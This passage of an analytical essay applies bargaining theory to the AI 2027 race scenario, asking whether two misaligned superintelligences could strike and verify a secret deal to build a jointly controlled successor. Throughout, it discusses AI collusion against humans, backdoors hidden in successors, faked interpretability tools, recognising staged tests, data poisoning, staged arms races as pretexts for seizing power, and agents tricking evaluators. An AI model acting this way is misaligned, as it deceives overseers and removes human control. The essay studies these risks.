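Culp is more doubtful that the AIs could enforce a deal than that they would have an incentive to make one. He gives a 69.9% probability that DeepCent-2 has enough influence over Agent-5 to make a contract better than competing, if negotiating had no downsides. It is also doubtful that the AIs could enforce his lottery to decide which of them survives.

There is a good theoretical case for a lottery. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that war is itself a lottery that destroys part of the prize. Both sides would do better with a draw that has the same odds and no damage, even if they enjoy risk or can't divide the prize. Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid internal wars.

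But the loser has little reason to accept the result. If DeepCent-2 loses the draw, it gets nothing by complying and still has a 10% chance if it fights. If Agent-5 loses, it gives up a 40% chance by complying. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which is of little use if the losing party can go to court anyway. Culp notes that no third party is stronger than both AIs and could carry out the deletion.

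The two AIs could build a machine to run the lottery, which both would check before giving it most of their hardware. This machine would be another jointly designed AI, with a simpler job than Consensus-1. The lottery would remove the need to combine their goals, but both AIs would still have to trust a new machine with that much hardware.

### Hidden strengths and surprise attacks

The calculations so far assume that both AIs agree on the odds. If both people in Fearon's $100 example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy both. For the two AIs, a deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 100%. Culp's numbers add up to 50%, so the AIs could be quite overconfident and a deal would still be possible. But if Agent-5 put its chances at 70% and DeepCent-2 put its own at 35%, no deal would be possible.

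Talking might not fix this, because each side gains from exaggerating its strength. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies but couldn't use it in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts and explaining the battle plan would have helped them counter it.

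Two AIs preparing cyberattacks would have the same problem. A secret flaw in an opponent's software is useful only until the opponent learns of it. If DeepCent-2 proved that it could shut down Agent-5's datacentres, it would also show Agent-5 what to repair.

Uncertainty about each other's capabilities and resolve may matter less as the AIs get to know each other. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, the fighters usually understand both quite well. Agent-5 thinks so fast that it could learn a lot about its opponent before any treaty. But DeepCent-2 might misjudge Agent-5, which is much smarter, even with all the relevant facts.

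A surprise attack could also destroy the deal. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing betrayal later, because the victim would be dead. In his model, peace can't last if A's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it strikes second by more than c₁ + c₂, the two sides' combined costs of fighting. In Culp's example, those costs are half of everything at stake, so the difference would have to be more than 50 percentage points.

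Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, they didn't think that someone would have to attack no matter what diplomacy achieved. The advantage might be enough to cause a war if a cyberattack could disable the other AI within minutes. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's theory to competition over advanced AI and concludes that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

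Fearon also considers stakes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually trade something else or draw lots. Galaxies and computing time are easy to divide, but safety may be harder. Agent-5's goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and a rival that keeps 20% of the resources could remain a threat. A successor that replaces both AIs would remove the rival while preserving the rival's share of the benefits. This could explain why the AIs merge instead of drawing a border, although it is an inference from Agent-5's goal.

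### When capable AIs would fight anyway

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has examined whether greater intelligence would solve these problems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni consider AIs that can make credible commitments and reveal private information in a way the other side can check. Such AIs could avoid many wars that humans can't. But the researchers warn that these abilities may not be enough, and that a war that is terrible for humans may not be bad by the AIs' own standards.

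The two fair-sounding rules in the table show how capable AIs could still fail to reach a deal. Suppose Agent-5 has irrevocably committed to taking at least 80%, and DeepCent-2 to taking at least 35%. Their demands add up to 115%, so they fight, even though both would prefer many possible deals to fighting. Before learning of the other's commitment, each AI might have seen its own as a clever way to get a better deal.

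Spite would also increase the share DeepCent-2 demands. Suppose it dislikes every percentage point that Agent-5 gets as much as it likes getting one itself. With Culp's odds, war is worth 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 to DeepCent-2. A share y is worth y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1, so it would refuse anything below 35%, compared with 10% before. Agent-5 would still prefer giving up 35% to war. But if both AIs were equally spiteful, one's gain would always be the other's loss, and no deal could make both better off than war.

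The settlement is much more plausible if the AIs are indifferent to each other. None of the misaligned goals in *AI 2027* involve beating a particular opponent, but it isn't hard to imagine a race training an AI to care about that.

### Would Agent-5 pay?

DeepCent trails OpenBrain in both compute and research, and in late 2027 it is three months behind. If Agent-5's collective does a century of thinking in six months, that lag amounts to about 50 years of thinking. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028.

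Culp finds an inconsistency here. Scott Alexander had defended the story's focus on a single American company by arguing that a fast takeoff would turn even a small lead into a huge gap in capabilities. By the same reasoning, DeepCent should also become irrelevant. Unlike OpenBrain's American competitors, DeepCent has a nuclear-armed state behind it. That gives DeepCent-2 a way to do damage but doesn't make it any smarter.

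The two AIs could make a deal even if one were much weaker. Suppose a war had a 1% chance of destroying both, and Agent-5 would win 99% of the time otherwise. Agent-5 should be willing to give DeepCent-2 up to about 2% of the future, and DeepCent-2 should accept about 1%. Agent-5 also seems willing to accept delay for safety. In December 2027 it could plausibly launch a coup, but it prefers to gain power slowly because humans could probably still shut it down if they tried.

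The growing lead is a bigger problem than the current one, because Agent-5 could agree to a share today and demand better terms next year. Suppose DeepCent-2 has a one-in-five chance of winning a war now and will have none next year, and war would destroy a fraction d of the stakes. Fighting now is worth 0.2(1 − d) to DeepCent-2. If it waits, the most it can expect in later bargaining is d, the damage that Agent-5 saves by avoiding war. Fighting now is better if

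0.2(1 − d) > d

which is true whenever d is below one sixth. (This ignores what DeepCent-2 might receive during the year of waiting, which hardly matters to an AI that plans for millions of years.) The calculation is a special case of Powell's result that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know all the facts.

If war carries Culp's 50% chance of destruction, DeepCent-2 should wait. But a stronger Agent-5 might learn to win with less destruction. If it could win a later war that destroyed only 5% of the stakes, DeepCent-2 could get at most 5% by bargaining then, compared with the 10% it could expect from fighting now. In that case, DeepCent-2 needs either an early war or a deal that Agent-5 can't renegotiate.

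Consensus-1 could provide such a deal by fixing the shares before the balance of power changes further. But the AIs reach their agreement in 2028 and only begin replacing themselves in 2029. Until then, DeepCent-2 has little more than a promise from an opponent that gets stronger every week.

Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid a preventive war by limiting or giving away some of its new strength. Agent-5 could share its research with DeepCent-2, much as Agent-4 gives the Chinese AI algorithmic insights in the AI Futures Project's early-2026 scenario. Some sharing would also help the two AIs design Consensus-1 together. But it would strengthen Agent-5's only serious rival, so Agent-5 would probably want to share just enough to preserve the deal.

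### Whether DeepCent-2's leverage lasts until 2029

Culp suggests several ways for DeepCent-2 to threaten a stronger AI. It could get China to threaten American labs or bomb their datacentres. It could also persuade the world that AI isn't worth the risk and that both models should be shut down.

The second threat would have been strongest in late 2027, when Beijing was already asking for a pause. But by the time DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, that chance has probably passed. The American public treats people who warn about Agent-5 as conspiracy theorists, and Washington could easily dismiss an accusation from a Chinese AI as propaganda.

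China's leaders would be easier to convince, and they have nuclear weapons. In early 2028 Agent-5 still depends on vulnerable datacentres, power stations and human workers, so a Chinese attack could set it back badly even if China lost the war. DeepCent-2 could threaten such an attack even if it were less intelligent than Agent-5, as long as it had enough influence over Chinese leaders to start a war or controlled enough weapons to start one itself.

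This leverage probably lasts longer because factories grow more slowly than AI capabilities. AI 2027 predicts that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year. If two such economies started at the same size three months apart, the earlier one would be only about 19% larger. Better American designs could widen the gap, and new missile interceptors could weaken China's nuclear threat. But in the story, both countries are heavily armed in 2029, with missiles that are harder to intercept.

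DeepCent-2 could therefore plausibly keep some bargaining power until the treaty, but only if its weapons remain useful against an AI that is decades ahead in thinking time. The story's balanced military build-up makes this easier to believe than its account of the AI race does. If Agent-5 found a way to disable China's arsenal in late 2028, it would have little reason to honour the private agreement.

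### Why the AIs ask for weapons after agreeing to peace

After the private agreement, each AI tells its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. These warnings seem wasteful if the AIs have already settled their differences.

The simplest explanation is that the weapons are a pretext. Fear of war gives the AIs special economic zones, robot factories and access to the military, all of which they can later use against humans. The heavy investment in more factories fits this explanation well. Fear of imminent war would also make both governments more willing to sign a treaty that replaces all their AIs at once.

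But some of the weapons, such as bird-sized drones that hunt insect-sized drones and interceptors for long-range missiles, seem designed for use against the other AI. A convincing pretext might need these too, since generals would notice if nobody was building defences. DeepCent-2 also has reason to want them, because its share depends on being able to hurt Agent-5 until Consensus-1 takes over.

In the bargaining model, arming could make the agreement more stable. In the example above, DeepCent-2 prefers an immediate war if the war would destroy less than a sixth of the stakes. More destructive weapons could raise the damage above that level, making waiting the better option. But weapons that reward a surprise attack would make the agreement less stable, as in the gunslinger example.

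The weapons could also be a hedge in case the successor can't be built or one AI cheats. The AI Futures Project makes this motive explicit in its early-2026 scenario, where Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to attempt a takeover if the treaty breaks down. Applying the same motive to Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 is an inference, as is the idea that the arms race is staged. The factories seem best explained as a pretext and the weapons as a hedge, and the AIs could easily have both motives.

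But staying armed forever would use up resources. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an opponent over the long term would take more resources than it expects to lose by eliminating the threat. The AIs have a third option, building a successor that makes deterrence unnecessary. This gives them a reason to accept the risks of Consensus-1 even if their weapons could prevent war for years.

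### Why not side with the humans?

If DeepCent-2 told the Chinese government what Agent-5 is doing and asked for a reward, a careful government might shut down both AIs, because DeepCent-2 is misaligned too. Threatening to expose Agent-5 is therefore useful to DeepCent-2, but following through would be a bad plan unless humans could credibly promise it something.

Agent-5 has even less reason to seek a human partner. It already has the American government's trust, compute and factories. A genuine alliance with the Americans would require giving them a real share of the future in return for help it mostly gets without doing so.

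Humans might still be attractive partners if they had more power. In the early-2026 scenario, Agent-4 considers both a takeover and a deal with humans. In November 2027, it and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They settle for a share of space because the American side is strong enough to make a deal worthwhile. An opponent without Elara-3's aversion to war would probably have demanded better terms. In the race ending, by contrast, humans have little left to trade by 2028 and no aligned superintelligence to negotiate for them.

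In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is for them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, partly because humans can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in agreements that depend on such reasoning.

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagrees that such cooperation is inevitable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that collusion among AIs is fragile when there are many of them with different abilities, knowledge and roles, and when people control how they interact. Each additional AI might refuse to join or might report the others. Yudkowsky's picture also contains a tension, because a method that lets AIs prove their intentions to one another might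 help humans check those intentions too, if humans could understand the checking or safely delegate it.

The race ending meets almost none of Drexler's conditions. Only two powerful AIs have to agree, each is deeply involved in its own country's government and military, and humans can't follow what they say to each other. Even someone who accepts his general argument could expect these two to collude. If OpenBrain had kept several capable AIs with separate training and no private channels between them, Agent-5 would have had to win over all of them.

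In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 finds the evidence against Agent-4 even though Agent-3 is misaligned too. It has no long-term plan that Agent-4 could offer to support, and it mostly does the monitoring job it was given. By the time Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 make their deal, no capable monitor like Agent-3 is left.

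## How each AI could check what the successor will do

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could both want the deal and still refuse to go through with it unless each knew beforehand what Consensus-1 would do. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's chips, neither of them can fix a mistake or punish a trick. *AI 2027* has the two AIs design Consensus-1 together but doesn't describe how either one checks the other's work. The slowdown ending shows why they would need to check. When Safer-4 bargains with DeepCent-2 there, neither trusts the other, and the scenario says there is "no question of trust between them".

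In the race ending, Agent-5 also has the advantage in checking the design, because it is much smarter than DeepCent-2. It can probably find anything DeepCent-2 hides there, while DeepCent-2 has a harder time finding what Agent-5 hides.

### Five chances to cheat

The AIs first agree on terms, and a dishonest partner can cheat at this stage without touching any code. Suppose the terms promise DeepCent-2 a fifth of all computer chips, but Agent-5 has already worked out that the best computers of the next century won't contain anything the treaty would count as a chip. Consensus-1 could then follow the agreement exactly while DeepCent-2 receives only a share of obsolete hardware. To prevent this, DeepCent-2 would have to foresee future technology about as well as Agent-5 does.

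Next they turn the terms into a design, which covers how Consensus-1 represents its goals and how it improves itself. Agent-5 could propose a design that is fair on the first day but drifts a little towards Agent-4's preferences with every upgrade. To catch this, DeepCent-2 would need to predict how the design would change over many rounds of self-improvement, which takes much more than understanding how it works at the start.

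Agent-5 could also interfere while Consensus-1 is being built. If any part of Consensus-1 comes from training, doctored data could give it a loyalty that appears nowhere in the design. DeepCent-2 would have to monitor every input and the computers doing the training. Such checks slow development. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to test its datasets repeatedly for poisoned data.

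Each side then inspects Consensus-1, and a side that wanted to cheat would try to corrupt the inspection. Agent-5 has already done this by giving OpenBrain a fake interpretability tool. Behavioural tests could also fail, because Consensus-1 might recognise them. Agent-4 recognised OpenBrain's staged temptations, which were shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaved well. DeepCent-2 would need its own inspection tools, as well as test situations that a superintelligence can't tell from real ones.

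Finally, both countries have to run the machine that the AIs inspected. Agent-5 could swap in a different version at the last moment or build a secret switch into the chips. Comparing two files bit by bit is easy, so a crude swap of the software shouldn't work. Chips are harder to check, because DeepCent-2 would have to confirm that the hardware does exactly what the blueprint shows.

In late 2027, Agent-5 gives secure government facilities copies of itself that are specially trained to keep secrets, but it builds "subtle backdoors and loopholes" into them so that they can pass useful secrets to the rest of the collective. DeepCent-2 may not know about these backdoors, but it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in the same position, so it should expect something similar in Consensus-1.

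### Instilling goals and confirming them

The scheme relies on the assumption that aligning a superintelligence to a treaty will be easy once someone can align one to a Spec. AI 2027 acknowledges that nobody can align a superintelligence today, but it expects the eventual solution to make "verifiable" treaties possible too.

The scenario claims both that the builders can give Consensus-1 the goals they agreed on and that the weaker builder can confirm that they did. The first claim could be true without the second, just as a locksmith can make a safe with only one key without the customer being able to confirm that there isn't a spare.

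The claim about instilling goals is fairly plausible within the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that Agent-4 can try designs that contain literal copies of itself, which humans can't do as easily. Consensus-1 could similarly contain copies of both parents. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has also done a century of its own thinking, and Agent-4 has already built Agent-5, a new kind of mind, to serve its interests.

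Gatlen Culp doubts that Agent-4 could have done this well. He gives a 7.4% probability that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 sufficiently within a month, and a 21.3% probability that Agent-4 would *believe* it had. If both numbers describe the same month, Agent-4 would be right at most about 35% of the time when it believed it had succeeded (7.4 divided by 21.3). These numbers are intuitions, and the two AIs building Consensus-1 have much longer than a month. Still, they illustrate that a builder's confidence in its own work may be unreliable even if nobody cheats.

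In the early-2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the three AIs that design Consensus-1 are fairly certain that they have built their deal into its goals, but "not entirely confident", because alignment is difficult. According to the less cautious commentary after the story, the AIs correctly trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. But having helped design a system is a weak reason to trust it when another designer wants to cheat.

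The same commentary says that many world leaders trust Consensus-1 and are betrayed partly because they are vastly less intelligent than Agent-4 and Deep-2, and so are easy to trick. In that scenario, the American AI has narrowly regained the lead by the time of the deal, so the two AIs designing Consensus-1 seem close enough in ability to check each other. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 could be in much the same position as the world leaders.

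### The lemons problem

Culp asks how DeepCent-2 could verify that a far more powerful Agent-5 isn't deceiving it, and compares this to the lemons problem in economics. Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $2,000, and only the sellers know which cars are good. A careful buyer won't pay more than the average, $6,000. The owners of good cars then keep them, and only the bad ones (the lemons) remain for sale.

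With Culp's odds, DeepCent-2 can expect 10% of the future from a war, so it would accept any larger share from a successor that it fully trusted. But suppose it gives Consensus-1 only a one-in-four chance of being honest and expects nothing from a dishonest one. It would then need a promise of 40%. At one in six it would need 60%, which is the most that an honest Agent-5 would give up, because Agent-5 can expect 40% from a war.

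A dishonest Agent-5 would promise DeepCent-2 60%, or even 90%, because it doesn't intend to keep the promise. Asking for more therefore doesn't protect DeepCent-2. An honest Agent-5 would refuse anything above 60%, so only one that plans to cheat would agree.

Better inspection would help, because it would change what Agent-5 has to gain. Suppose they agree on a 65–35 split. Cheating successfully would give Agent-5 everything, while getting caught would lead to a war worth 40%. If DeepCent-2 catches a cheat with probability r, cheating earns Agent-5 an average of

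100% − 60% × r

which is less than the honest 65% when r is above 58%. DeepCent-2 doesn't have to catch every trick, but it has to catch more than half of them.

This depends heavily on how destructive a war would be. In the table, Agent-5 is always four times as likely to win as DeepCent-2, while the chance that a war destroys both varies. The middle column assumes that Agent-5 makes the highest offer it honestly can without ending up worse off than if it fought, and the last column assumes that the AIs equally split what they gain by avoiding war.

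| Chance that war destroys both AIs | How sure DeepCent-2 must be that Consensus-1 is honest | How often it must catch cheating to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 58% |
| 10% | 64% | 82% |
| 1% | 95% | 98% |

If Agent-5 could win a war with fairly little destruction, it would give up a lot by being honest and risk little by cheating. So as Agent-5 gets stronger, DeepCent-2's inspection has to get better, but its ability to inspect would probably get worse.

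### Designs that DeepCent-2 could read

The most direct method is to make Consensus-1 simple enough for DeepCent-2 to understand. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is already partly readable code, so a superintelligence doesn't have to consist entirely of opaque trained weights. The two AIs could require Consensus-1 to be readable too, and reject any part that DeepCent-2 can't understand.

But *AI 2027* describes this code as "very long and arcane", so being able to read it doesn't guarantee understanding it. In late 2027 OpenBrain's staff can still read all the code in their datacentre. They can't understand it, so Agent-5 doesn't show them a fake version, which they might detect. DeepCent-2 would do much better, and it could divide the reading among many copies of itself. But a trick might still be spread across distant parts of the program, each of which looks harmless to the copy reading it.

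It might be safer to reverse the roles and have DeepCent-2 write the design while Agent-5 inspects it. DeepCent-2 would understand what it had written, and Agent-5 is the better inspector. Agent-5 could then cheat mainly by noticing a mistake that happened to favour it and keeping quiet. That would give it far less room to cheat than writing its own backdoor, although a much smarter AI might find quite a lot of useful mistakes. Consensus-1 would also be less capable if DeepCent-2 designed it. The two AIs might accept this at first, since Consensus-1 would control nearly all the chips anyway, but they would face the same checking problem again when it wanted to upgrade itself.

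Each AI could also build some of the parts and dismantle samples of the other's. Suppose Agent-5 has to deliver 100 supposedly identical copies of a component, and DeepCent-2 picks 99 at random to dismantle. Spoiling a single copy would almost never work, so Agent-5 would have to spoil most of them. If DeepCent-2 had an independent 5% chance of spotting the flaw in each copy, it would catch a flaw present in all of them more than 99% of the time. But the chances wouldn't be independent. A trick that DeepCent-2 fails to understand in the first copy will probably fool it in the other 98 as well, so random inspection does little against sabotage that is too clever for it to recognise.

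The slowdown ending has a more encouraging example. OpenBrain's researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them from each other, and ask them all the same questions about their earlier research. The versions can agree on the simple story that their interpretability methods are too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another on the details. With the help of a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies, the researchers work out that it has mostly solved interpretability and is hiding the results, which are complicated but not entirely beyond human understanding.

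A weaker mind can sometimes expose a stronger one if it controls the conditions. Agent-5 would probably refuse to hand over isolated copies of itself because they would reveal too much. But prototypes of Consensus-1 would belong to both AIs, and DeepCent-2 could question as many of them as it liked. This works best if the prototypes have to improvise their lies, because their answers would agree if Agent-5 had prepared the same good cover story for all of them.

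All of this takes time, and Culp worries that slow checking could make human overseers suspicious or let someone else build a more capable AI. Neither seems likely in 2028, when officials trust their AIs and nobody else is close. But a long inspection weakens DeepCent-2's threat to go to war if it finds a problem, because Agent-5 keeps getting stronger even if the parents freeze the design while DeepCent-2 inspects it.

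### Who makes the inspection tools?

DeepCent-2 can't safely use tools that Agent-5 made, and Agent-5 has little reason to accept results from tools that DeepCent-2 made. In the slowdown ending, a similar dispute arises in June 2028, when American diplomats, advised by Safer-4, offer China a set of tests that would show whether DeepCent-2 is misaligned. The Chinese have their older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it may have been in charge of security in China's datacentres for some time, and the two sides don't resolve the dispute.

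Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that China wouldn't trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and that Chinese AIs could rig their own to make honest Americans look like liars.

Two AIs that want a deal could build the checking tools together, an option the diplomats lacked. This only helps if a tool is much easier to check than Consensus-1 itself. A program for reading a superintelligence's thoughts probably isn't, because it has to contain a lot of knowledge about how such minds work, and either AI could hide a trick anywhere in it. A program that checks mathematical proofs is a much better candidate.

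### What programs can prove about each other

Open-source game theory studies players that can read each other's code. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let the players submit programs that read each other before choosing. In his solution, as described in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting something else, because any change makes the other program defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such arrangements "very brittle",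 because two programs that would behave identically defect against each other if their code differs at all. They prefer programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does.

A check that fails if even one bit differs would be useful in the last step of the handover, when both countries need the same file and any difference should stop the process. But an exact match would show only that America and China have the same Consensus-1, not what its goals are.

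*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches every proof up to k characters long and cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

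Two DUPOC programs cooperate with each other for large enough k, even though each waits for proof about the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates and builds on this result, which follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. The two programs fit this condition because finding a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate.

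The mirror-image program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues match it against a program that always defects. If CUPOD can search only proofs of up to 10 characters, it doesn't find one, so it cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. CUPOD can read all of its opponent's code in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the limit on proof length.

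DeepCent-2 faces a similar choice before it gives up its chips. It could refuse to hand them over without proof that Consensus-1 is honest. Agent-5 couldn't trick it then, but DeepCent-2 might reject an honest successor because it isn't clever enough to verify it. Or it could hand them over unless it can prove there is a trick, which relies on its own ability to find one. That seems risky against Agent-5, though whether refusing is better depends on how bad war would be.

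### Why readable code is a strong assumption

These results assume that each program sees the other's true code. Duclaux and colleagues call this a "strong descriptive assumption", because in practice an AI may only be able to question another model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company built it. They therefore study partial transparency, where a program receives probabilities for which program it is facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful strategies spread through a population.

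That fits the calculation above, in which DeepCent-2 needs only a good enough chance of catching a cheat, not a perfect view. Full visibility is also easier to arrange for Consensus-1 than for two AIs that remain in place, because both parents can have a complete copy of the successor without exposing their own code.

An inspector who can see every weight of a trained network may still have no feasible way to find behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in it. This is a strong reason to keep trained parts out of the successor's goals, or at least to keep those parts small.

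Formal proof is attractive because checking a proof takes much less intelligence than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a programming language whose core, or kernel, checks each proof mechanically. Agent-5 could similarly write the code for Consensus-1 along with a proof that it has some property, and DeepCent-2 could check the proof with software it trusts, without needing to know how Agent-5 came up with the proof.

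A proof about Consensus-1's code supports a claim about the physical world, such as "Consensus-1 will give DeepCent-2 a fifth of all resources", only if the definitions of "resources" and "DeepCent-2" are right, the sensors work, and the chips run the code faithfully. Agent-5 could hide its trick in any of these and still supply a valid proof.

Proofs about programs can also be surprisingly hard. DUPOC and CUPOD are only a few lines each, but the outcome when they play each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it in 2026. Some of their other results still depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be. Superintelligences would presumably be much better at such proofs, and they could design Consensus-1 from the start to make proofs about it easy.

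The parent AIs might prove narrow facts about the code, for example that no later order can change the section containing the treaty, or that the program applies the same rule to both parents' goals. They would need other methods to check what the goals mean. The proofs would remove some, but not all, of Agent-5's best opportunities to cheat.

### AIs that examine other AIs

Real AIs can already read and respond to each other's code in very simple settings. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple game about coins. Each program received its opponent's source code before play began. The models developed programs that parsed this code and adapted their strategy to it.

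*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that the original theory faces "significant practical hurdles" and instead uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of code, which judge what an opponent's program is meant to do without a formal proof. This is probably closer to how DeepCent-2 would read most of Consensus-1. But this method lacks the guarantee that made DUPOC safe, because a writer who knows how the model interprets code can try to write code that misleads it.

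A strategy for the prisoner's dilemma chooses between two moves and fits in a short script, while Consensus-1 has to act in the whole world for millions of years. These experiments show that AIs can use each other's code to choose a strategy, which makes the idea of checking a successor's code less far-fetched, but they are almost no evidence that a weaker AI could find a backdoor left by a much stronger one.

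AIs may also cooperate without much checking. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, which looked individually irrational. But agents from one company are more like the copies inside Agent-4's collective than like Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, which come from rival countries and have different goals. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether DeepCent-2 could safely skip the inspection.

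The closest example of the inspection DeepCent-2 needs is in a fictional scenario the AI Futures Project published in early 2026. In it, the American President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other's alignment. The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of both and gives them each other's complete memories and output logs. Over a week, the copies run hundreds of tests. They decode each other's memories, set each other real tasks while watching for sabotage, and look inside each other's networks for signs of deception.

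Elara-3 correctly becomes more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, even though Agent-4 is more intelligent. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. According to the scenario, the truth gives an honest AI an advantage here, because false stories contain inconsistencies that reality doesn't.

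If that is right, DeepCent-2 has a better chance of finding a trick than the difference in intelligence suggests, because it only has to convince itself, while Elara-3 also had to convince a government. But the AI that Elara-3 examined had a long history of lies to uncover. Consensus-1 would be newly built, so DeepCent-2 would have to find the trick in its design or in tests of prototypes.

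## Whether replacing the old AIs in stages removes the need for trust

Suppose DeepCent-2 has inspected Consensus-1 and accepts the design. Both old AIs still have to hand over the chips they run on, and each would gain by keeping its own chips while the other handed theirs over. In *AI 2027*, the chips are replaced bit by bit on both sides at once. *AI 2027* claims in its box on coordination technology that this "eliminates the need for trust or goodwill on either side", because neither AI has to worry about the other going back on the deal.

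The box gives an example in which one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete. The treaty binds the new AIs on the defector's own territory, so they turn against the defector, which then has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. Secret datacentres are supposed to fail for a similar reason. Either side could easily hide some old AIs, but once Consensus-1 runs on most of that side's machines, it has to find and expose them.

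### The stronger side's early window

The example works best if the two sides are about equal. A small model, which doesn't come from AI 2027, shows what happens if they aren't. Suppose fighting strength is proportional to the number of chips, the stronger side starts with k times as many as the weaker side, and both have replaced the same fraction f. If the stronger side defects, it has

k(1 − f) against 1 + kf

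The 1 represents everything the weaker side has, old and new, and kf represents the part of the defector's stock that now runs Consensus-1.

For equal sides at 30%, this gives 0.7 against 1.3, so the box is right that defecting would be very risky. But a side that started with five times as many chips would have 3.5 against 2.5 at the same point, and could still expect to win. It stops being stronger only when

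f = (k − 1)/2k

which is 25% for k = 2 and 40% for k = 5.

Both ratios appear in the story. In August 2027 OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent. In the slowdown ending, the American government sells OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' compute, which gives it a fivefold advantage over China. AI 2027 doesn't state the ratio for 2029 in the race ending. Agent-5 probably gets more out of each chip than DeepCent-2 does, so its effective k could be well above 2. But for any k, the window for defecting closes before the halfway point, because at 50% the defector's old chips only match its new ones, and the weaker side's chips are then enough to put the defector at a disadvantage.

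The window is also less alarming than it looks, because the stronger side preferred a deal to a war even before the swap, when its advantage was k to 1. As long as Consensus-1 is honest, each chip it replaces makes an attack less promising. The greater danger is that the stronger side can see its advantage running out, so if it has second thoughts about the deal, it has to act on them early.

The stronger side could reassure the weaker side by replacing its chips first. In the model, all of the weaker side's chips, old or new, oppose the stronger side if it defects, so only the stronger side's own progress affects whether it can win. With k = 5, the stronger side could replace 40% of its chips before the weaker side replaced any, and the weaker side still could not win, with 1 against 5. In the slowdown ending, both countries upgrade their datacentres incrementally so that they finish around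 the same time. This gives the weaker side less protection at the start than it could have, even though it looks fair.

Each batch also has to be small, because chips can't be used while workers are swapping them. If one of two equal sides switched off a fifth of its chips before any new ones were ready, its opponent could attack with 25% more working chips.

### When every new chip works for one side

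So far Consensus-1 has enforced the treaty. Suppose instead that Agent-5 hid a loyalty to itself in the design and DeepCent-2 failed to find it. Agent-5 then loses nothing by replacing its own chips, and it gains every chip that DeepCent-2 replaces. The balance becomes

k + f against 1 − f

For a stronger side that starts with twice as many chips, the two cases look like this:

| Share replaced on both sides | Consensus-1 enforces the treaty | Consensus-1 secretly serves the stronger side |
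|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 against 1 | 2 against 1 |
| 25% | 1.5 against 1.5 | 2.25 against 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 against 2 | 2.5 against 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 against 2.5 | 2.75 against 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 against 3 | 3 against 0 |

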